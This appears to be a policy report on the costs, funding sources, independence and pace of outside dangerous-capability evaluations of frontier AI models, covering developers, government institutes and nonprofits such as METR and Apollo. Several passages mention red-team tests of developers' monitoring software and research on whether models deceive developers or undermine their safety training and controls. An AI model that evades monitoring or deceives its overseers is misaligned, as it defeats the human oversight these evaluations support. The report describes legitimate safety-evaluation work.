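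Dangerous capability results are harder to share, for the same reasons that evaluators keep the tests private. Evaluators could still exchange full records privately and publish the model version, scaffold, token budget and number of runs. Without those details, a result can be misleading. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing only the testing software can change a benchmark score by more than five points.

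Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a broken tool stops a model from completing an attack and three organisations rely on that one result, all three will believe the model is safer than it is. Repeating a few of the hardest runs independently would use up some of the savings but give them a chance to find the fault.

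## Who pays for these assessments now?

Developers pay to test their own models, and they also give outside evaluators access to the models and often free tokens. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Donors cover most costs of nonprofit evaluators such as METR and have paid for several widely used tests. Published accounts rarely cover assessments individually, so the table shows who usually pays each cost, without exact shares.

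| Cost | Developer's own assessment | Government institute | Nonprofit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Developer | Taxpayers, perhaps with free tokens from the developer | Developer (free tokens) and donors |
| Access to unreleased models | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Building tests | Developer, sometimes using tests that donors funded | Taxpayers, sometimes using tests that donors funded | Donors |
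| Staff | Developer | Taxpayers | Donors, with a little public money |
| Contractors and outside experts | Developer | Taxpayers | Donors |
| Human trials | Developer | Taxpayers | Donors, sometimes with industry money |

Commercial evaluators belong in the contractor row, because whoever hires them pays.

### Developers

The largest spending commitment a developer has made public is for outside evaluation. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

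Spread evenly, Anthropic's share is $200 million a year. That would pay for more than 200 full assessments at the middle-case cost of $920,000, far more than the number of models it releases. Dangerous capability assessments are therefore probably a small part of the plan. Accenture's staff will also test safeguards and check whether models behave as intended. They will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and see whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The $1 billion is Anthropic's forecast of what it will spend.

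Accenture, as an evaluator, is paying part of the cost itself with $1 billion of its own money, presumably in the hope of selling similar work to other companies. It already has a close relationship with Anthropic, and is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet.

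### Government institutes

AISI has an annual budget of £66 million, or about $88 million at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. That covers the whole institute, which also studies how to control AI systems, how AI influences people and how society can adapt. It has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. AISI does not publish how much of this budget goes to assessments, but twenty full assessments a year at the middle-case cost would take about a fifth of it.

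In addition to the £66 million, the British government gives AISI priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers also use these programmes, so their value should not be added to AISI's budget. AISI can use public computers to run open models and its own experiments, but a closed model normally runs on machines that its developer controls or rents, so the evaluator still needs tokens from the developer.

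Some developer money also goes through AISI. The British government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes £5.6 million from OpenAI for the institute's Alignment Project. The project funds research on keeping AI systems safe and under control, not tests of OpenAI's models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. Congress allocated it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The $10 million has to cover all of CAISI's work, including standards. If CAISI spent it all on testing, it could pay for about 11 full assessments, or five laboratory trials the size of Active Site's.

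In January 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). A draft bill from June would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026), slightly more than AISI has. The draft is not law, and even if it passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

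The European Union pays METR, a nonprofit in the United States, to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR does not state the contract's value, but says the income is a small part of its total. It also lists AISI among its funders, so it receives public money from both the UK and the EU.

### Donors and nonprofit evaluators

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals. METR's *Updates* records that the organization raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

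Donors may pay the $71 million in commitments over several years, and METR plans to spend only part of it on risk assessments. The rest is for research on autonomous capabilities, investigations of AI incidents and tests of the software that companies use to monitor their models. METR's website lists at least 27 technical staff. At its advertised salaries, they would cost $7.7 million to $13.6 million a year, so the commitments would cover their pay for five to nine years if METR had no other expenses.

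METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising appeal, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. The change removes a possible conflict of interest, but it also excludes potential donors who know the subject well and earn a great deal.

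Philanthropy has also subsidised governments and companies. When METR received its first large institutional funding, its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) said part of the money would go towards helping companies and governments run tests. METR has since released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, which it says at least one government unit uses. METR also benefits from government spending, since it now runs its own tests on Inspect, which British taxpayers paid for.

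Open Philanthropy has paid for tests that others then used. Its call for proposals, open until April 2025, offered grants typically of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. The funder noted that benchmarks from an earlier round had already been used to test models before release. The British and American institutes' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 included LAB-Bench, Cybench and METR's task collections. In such cases a donor pays the fixed cost of building the tests and a government pays only the marginal cost of using them. A budget for one assessment that leaves out the donor's share understates the cost for anyone who has to build replacement tests.

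### What no invoice shows

Free model use is the clearest example of a hidden contribution. METR acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on risk assessments and provided it with access and tokens.

The tokens used in a single assessment are worth fairly little. METR's usual test needs about $10,000 worth, and all the computing in the middle-case full assessment costs $112,000. Research could use far more. If each of METR's 27 technical staff used $2,400 of AI a day, as OpenAI's median researcher does, the bill over 240 working days would be about $15.6 million at list prices, more than their combined salaries. Nothing published shows that METR uses that much, but the comparison suggests that free tokens could become one of an evaluator's largest sources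 of support without appearing as income.

Free access usually costs the developer less than it saves the evaluator. A company with spare chips pays only to run them, while the evaluator saves the full list price. Barnes lists free access among METR's conflicting incentives, because an organisation that relies on it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

If evaluators don't get free tokens for public models, a donor can pay for the tokens instead. Access to an unreleased model has no list price, and a donor can't buy it if the developer doesn't want to share the model.

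Developers also contribute staff time. For METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used those models. Employees had to prepare that access and answer questions. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring software, and in October METR published a similar three-week test that one of its employees conducted at OpenAI with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

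Those two exercises tested monitoring, not dangerous capabilities, but they give a sense of the scale. If two of a developer's engineers spent half their time for three weeks helping a visitor, they would put in 120 hours, worth $17,000 to $30,000 at METR's pay rates. A developer probably pays its engineers more than that, and it also loses the other work they would have done.

Donors also bear hidden costs. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company had supplied equipment and workspace for six people. If METR still takes no money from AI companies, its donors pay the six salaries, which would total $1.7 million to $3 million a year for full-time work at METR's advertised rates. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from its publications,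 so both sides also have to spend time agreeing on the text.

Evaluators also have to pay to protect the confidential information they hold. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with deeper access has more to protect, and a nonprofit pays for the extra protection out of donations.

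AI companies also influence the costs they don't pay. Barnes writes that METR has to compete with salaries at frontier developers because it needs people who might otherwise work there. As pay in the industry rises, the same donation buys fewer hours of assessment.

### Mixed funding for a human trial

The cost of an assessment can be hard to assign to one payer. Active Site thanks the Frontier Model Forum, which is the AI developers' industry body, and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for supporting the $1.9 million laboratory trial of AI and novices. It does not say how much each gave.

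Developers probably contributed in kind too, since the models ran without safety classifiers, which an ordinary customer could not normally arrange. The companies' permission mattered more than the tokens, which were worth about 0.3% of the trial's budget at the price of a current model.

Because the randomisation was independent and the judging was blinded, industry support does not make the result untrustworthy. But the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, also sat on the trial's advisory board, and the companies behind the Forum had an obvious interest in the finding that AI gave no clear advantage. Publishing each funder's share and role would help readers judge how much to rely on those safeguards.

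### What do the state laws make developers pay for?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law does not list required tests or set a minimum budget, and a developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so.

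The law makes some voluntary promises binding. If a company commits in its framework to running an uplift trial before releasing a certain kind of model, it has to either pay for the trial or publish a revised framework with its reasons for the change. A company could avoid that expense by promising less in the first place.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but they choose their own tests and need no annual audit.

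Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which means paying an outside organisation. However, the audit checks compliance with the law and might not involve any testing. None of the three laws clearly requires a developer to pay an outsider to test a model.

Hiring third-party evaluators, giving them free tokens or early access, and funding human trials all remain voluntary unless a company has written them into its framework. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Because the pledge allows either, a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who never runs a model, which affects the cost.

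### Should developers pay?

Developers create the risk, earn the revenue, and can easily afford the tests. When donors pay for evaluators to work inside a developer's company, they are covering one of its business costs. Charging developers would also make them pay more for more dangerous models, because models close to a dangerous-capability threshold cost more to assess.

A developer who pays for an assessment can usually also choose who does it. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid bad news, and can do so without falsifying anything. It might test one scaffold instead of three, or stop at a token budget that the model has not exhausted. The score would be accurate for that test but would understate the model's capabilities, and few readers would notice. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it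 financially. Accenture is large enough that it is unlikely to depend on one client's fees, though it also has a commercial relationship to protect. A small nonprofit that depended on the same contract would be in a much weaker position.

Outside funding lets evaluators choose what they study and publish unwelcome results without losing their income. METR says independent funding allows it to pursue the most promising research. Its Frontier Risk Report, for example, examined four companies' internal use of AI agents rather than a single model at its release. A developer that wanted only evidence for a release decision would have had little reason to commission it.

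In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this independence is largely an illusion. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where similar ties would often disqualify an accountant.

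The objection about access is correct, and more donations would not resolve it, but the source of the money still matters. If Anthropic withdrew access, METR would lose a project, but it could say so publicly and its staff would keep their jobs. An evaluator that relied on Anthropic's fees would also lose the money it needs to pay its staff.

Who pays the people who choose the tests and interpret the results matters much more for independence than who pays for the tokens. A developer can donate tokens with little effect on independence, as long as the evaluator decides how many to use. In the middle-case assessment, staff and outside experts cost $428,000, so funding them independently would cost about $8.6 million a year for 20 assessments. That is less than CAISI's whole allocation for 2026 and about a tenth of AISI's annual budget.

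## Can evaluators keep pace with the release of new models?

Evaluators cannot keep pace if that means fully assessing every frontier model before its release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released about 13 frontier models in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 11 in all of 2025. Outside evaluators published results for only some of them, often weeks or months late. More money would help with part of the problem, but developers decide how much time and access evaluators get before a release, and after it evaluators mostly lack skilled staff.

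### How many frontier models come out each year?

The count below includes a general-purpose model if at release it was the company's most capable generally available model, or a stronger one available only to selected users. It leaves out cheaper lines such as Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, specialised coding models, and updates under an existing name. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models with the same number count as one, because Anthropic applies test results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 as well.

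| Developer | 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable/Mythos 5, Fable/Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Total | 11 | 13 |

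The Anthropic and Google models appear in the companies' own lists of model reports or in *Anthropic models*, a third-party list. The OpenAI models come from the company's announcements and METR's records. The count stops at the end of October, so it excludes GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on 17 November according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions.

Some cases are a matter of judgement. The count includes Opus 5.5 because Anthropic (2026) calls it "our new leading model". It excludes Opus 5 because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Google released four new Flash models between May and September, and if each outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 2026 total would be 17.

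Thirteen models in ten months is a rate of 15.6 a year, or 1.4 times the 2025 figure. Growth is faster if the count includes the cheaper lines. On that count, Anthropic and Google released 15 models in 2025 and 20 in the first ten months of 2026, which is 1.6 times the 2025 rate. The dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* show when each report was last updated, so one or two models may have been released in an earlier year.

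OpenAI's releases of smaller models are too irregular to count in the same way. In August, it released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names but kept the July versions in two of its products, so it had to tell them apart by month. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If an evaluator publishes a result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without a date, readers will be unsure which version it describes.

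Government institutes also test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026, AISI published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. These three bring the total for the ten months to 16.

### How many did evaluators report on, and how soon?

METR's log of time-horizon results lists nine of the 11 models from 2025, if a coding version of GPT-5.1 counts as GPT-5.1. By 8 May 2026, METR had reported on four of the six counted models released between January and early May, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 missing. METR warns that it has limited capacity and may skip releases entirely. It used some of that capacity on models outside this count, including Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

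AISI published cyber results for at least four of the 13 models from 2026 (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra). The count may be higher because AISI also publishes studies of several models at once. It also runs internal evaluations that it never reports in full, so the count is a better measure of what the public can learn than of what AISI knows.

Evaluators' speed varied widely, as these examples show:

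| Model | Released | Published result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR, 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | METR, 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | METR, 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | AISI (Zero Energy), 1 December 2026 | 89 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | AISI (Zero Energy), 1 December 2026 | 14 days |

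Evaluators can publish results on the day a model is released only if they get access to it beforehand. AISI also had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. It finished its Zero Energy runs on 13 November, four days before the release, so the 14-day gap reflects the time it took to publish. A developer can act on findings it receives privately, but customers and lawmakers have to wait until the findings are published.

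### Days instead of weeks

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testing groups, and its usage cap kept them from running large evaluations in the time they had.

Axios gives no figures for the caps, but an example shows how much they could slow testing. If a developer allowed 2 million tokens a minute and four groups shared them equally, each group would get 720 million tokens a day. At 12 million tokens per run, which is roughly what AISI's March average of $10 would buy at Claude Opus prices, a group would need about eight days to run AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks five times each. If every run used its full budget of 50 million tokens, the group would need 33 days.

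A group with five days would have to run fewer repeats or set smaller token budgets, and spending more money wouldn't help unless the developer agreed to raise the cap.

METR's usual test takes at least one or two weeks, and human trials take longer. Righetti writes in the METR post on the Active Site trial that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing training a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial's eight weeks.

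### How fast would budgets have to grow?

An evaluator's yearly cost is the number of models it assesses multiplied by the cost of each. If the number of releases grows by a factor r in a year, and the cost per model by a factor c, the evaluator can keep covering the same share of models only if

> next year's budget = this year's budget × r × c

The release counts give r = 1.4 under the narrow rule and 1.6 under the broad one. Both values are measured, but from less than two years of releases.

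Nobody has measured c for a full assessment, so the values here are calculated. The lowest value, 1.0, applies if the evaluator reuses the same tests at the same price. The middle value, about 2, applies if computing costs in the $920,000 budget grow sixfold, in line with AISI's slower doubling time for cyber tasks, and all other costs grow by 50%. If computing costs grow 16-fold instead, c is 3.3.

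The table starts from 16 full assessments a year at $920,000 each.

| Case | r | c | r × c | This year | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | $15 million | $21 million | $29 million |
| Middle | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | $15 million | $41 million | $115 million |
| High | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.3 | $15 million | $78 million | $410 million |

In the middle case, the bill exceeds AISI's entire current budget within two years. If an evaluator can assess ten models this year and its budget stays flat, next year it could assess ten in the low case, five in the middle case and three in the high case. The number of releases would also grow, so the share it covered would fall to about 71%, 36% and 19% of this year's share, respectively.

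The formula overstates the growth somewhat, because more releases spread the cost of each test over more models. About $380,000 of the $920,000 pays for tests and security. If yearly spending on those stayed the same while releases rose by 40%, the low case would need only about 25% more money. That saving disappears if testing the extra models means the tests need replacing sooner.

Evaluators can also keep r low by testing some models less. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Claude Haiku 5.5's biological and chemical abilities, and skipped the tests with human experts and participants, because the model is not at the frontier. It also based some conclusions about Claude Sonnet 5.5 on those it had reached about the more capable Opus 5.5. This is reasonable as long as the larger model is more capable in the area being assessed. The order of the models can change from one skill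 to another, since Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences.

### Money, staff or access?

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, sees access as the main problem. He told Axios that companies voluntarily give evaluators access to unreleased models, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all follow from this.

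One way to test his account is to look at what happens after a model's release, when anyone can buy tokens and the access problem largely goes away. If access were the only difficulty, evaluators should catch up soon afterwards. But in May 2026, METR still had no time horizons for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, although both were public. Money is an unlikely explanation, since the tokens for METR's usual test cost about $10,000. The remaining explanations are staff time and the tests themselves. METR publishes only estimates it is confident in, and its nearly saturated tasks may not have produced a usable one for models that strong.

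Open-weight models allow a similar check, because their developers can't limit access once the weights are public. AISI reported on GLM-5.2 within about a month of its release. But it did no elicitation work specific to the open models and says this probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. AISI would presumably have tried if it had plenty of spare engineers.

Deeper access also takes up staff. The six METR employees with access inside Anthropic equal more than a fifth of the number of technical staff listed on METR's website. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR is also one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, so two of the largest developers are drawing on some of the same people.

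Before release, though, Chan's account fits the evidence well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of that. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, studies whether models deceive their developers. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by early December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project and that it might be unable to reach a definite finding. More staff or money would not have changed that.

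Money matters most when evaluators need new tests. EquiStamp, the evaluation contractor, has been asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would be bidding for these flaws against the Russian and North Korean governments, which push up prices. When he raised this with one frontier developer, it suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. A larger budget would solve Canal's problem, unlike Apollo's.

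A legal right of access would therefore do more for testing before release than another large donation to an evaluator. It would also expose the staff shortage, because evaluators would have more models to test with the same number of people. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies. For now, developers can narrow a project or decline it.

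### Human trials twice a year

Righetti accepts that running a laboratory trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes running one perhaps twice a year, testing several models together, while developers keep using quick tests on each new model. The trials would show whether the quick tests reliably predict what people can do in a laboratory.

Two trials at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million a year, or about $240,000 for each of 16 models. That is well below the $633,000 per model in the middle-case budget, which divides the cost among only three models. But a pooled trial mainly shows what novices can do with the best models available at the time, and provides little information about any single model.

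The main weakness is delay. A model released just after a trial begins can't be tested until the next trial starts six months later, and the laboratory sessions take two more months. Active Site's sessions ended in August 2025 and its paper came out in 2026, at least four months later. At that pace, results could be published a year after the model's release.

Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models appear. Two trials a year would involve about 306 people. Dividing them evenly among 15.6 releases would leave about 20 people per model, or ten in each group, which is too few to detect anything but an enormous effect. Organisers would have to pool results across models and lose some of the speed they had gained.

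A delay of some months may be acceptable for a closed model, because the developer can still tighten its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it if a trial shows that the model helps novices more than expected. Filters that block dangerous requests take months to develop, so Righetti wants companies to have them working before a trial shows they are needed.

The plan fails when a release can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. If a trial shows six months later that the model is dangerous, evaluators can warn people, but nobody can recall the model. The same would be true of a closed model if someone stole its weights. Righetti says the plan also fails when the harm that could happen between trials is intolerable or when the trials are too far apart.

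Trials of closed models might still give early warning about open ones. AISI found that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI measured only cyber skills, and the gap in biology could well be different. If it is similar, a trial that began the day a closed model came out and took six months might just produce results before the release of an equally capable open model. A trial that began six months after the closed model's release would probably finish too late.

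Evaluators have to assess an open-weight model before the developer releases its weights. This was partly possible with Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI published a preliminary cyber assessment in July, before the planned release of the weights at the end of the month. A few weeks are enough for cyber tests, but the developer would have to hold the weights back longer for an eight-week laboratory trial.

### Testing during training

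Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important moment to test for, because a capable model that pursues its own aims could cause harm while its developer is still training or evaluating it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened too early in development for a check on the finished model to prevent it.

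Starting earlier would also ease the time pressure. An evaluator who has worked with unfinished versions of a model for months can choose a scaffold, fix broken tasks and learn how the model tends to behave before the final version arrives. The last round of testing might then take only a few days.

Repeating the quick tests at four points in training would add about $188,000 per model at $47,000 a time, a fifth of the cost of a full assessment. An unfinished model may lack abilities that appear late in training, so evaluators would still need to run a final test even if early results were reassuring.

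OpenAI already does some of this itself. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before staff can use it internally. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months to give an outside view of training, evaluations and internal use. If Apollo paid METR's advertised salaries, the team would cost $571,000 to $1 million, about as much as a full assessment.

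The team will study whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. This covers only part of the autonomy domain and leaves out biology and cyberattacks. Covering those inside every large developer would take several more teams, drawn from the same small pool of people.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such projects "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The dispute over the pilot's scope suggests that the concern about access is justified.

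### Slower releases

Developers could also give evaluators more time by slowing down. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, which puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. The delay was not a response to any incident, and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

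A six-week delay before training gives evaluators time to build tasks and hire people, but no model to test. When the model is finished, they may have as few days to test it as before.

The second measure comes closer to what evaluators need. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve later models. METR's usual test takes about that long when nothing goes badly wrong, so an outside team with access from the first day could finish one before Anthropic began using the model to speed up its own work. However, the wait is an experiment that Anthropic can end, and it is far too short for a laboratory trial. It also applies to internal research, so it doesn't by itself postpone a public release.

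Neither measure necessarily changes how often models come out. By the count above, Anthropic released a frontier model about every six weeks in 2026. A single six-week delay would push back later releases without changing the gaps between them. If Anthropic added six weeks to every gap, it would release half as many models, and the total for the three companies would fall by about a quarter. If all three halved their releases, r would drop from 1.4 to 0.7, and next year's budget in the middle case would need to be 1.4 times this year's instead of 2.8 times. But each model might then be a bigger advance on the last and cost more to assess.

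Companies have a reason not to delay alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a delay slows a company down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower.

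A delay helps evaluators most when it falls between the end of training and general release, when the model exists but few people can use it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to users selected by the US government, and OpenAI said it would continue testing during this preview. If outside evaluators were among the first users and had a generous token limit, a preview of four to six weeks would give them time to run METR's usual test, a full set of cyber tasks and a trial of written plans, but not a laboratory trial.
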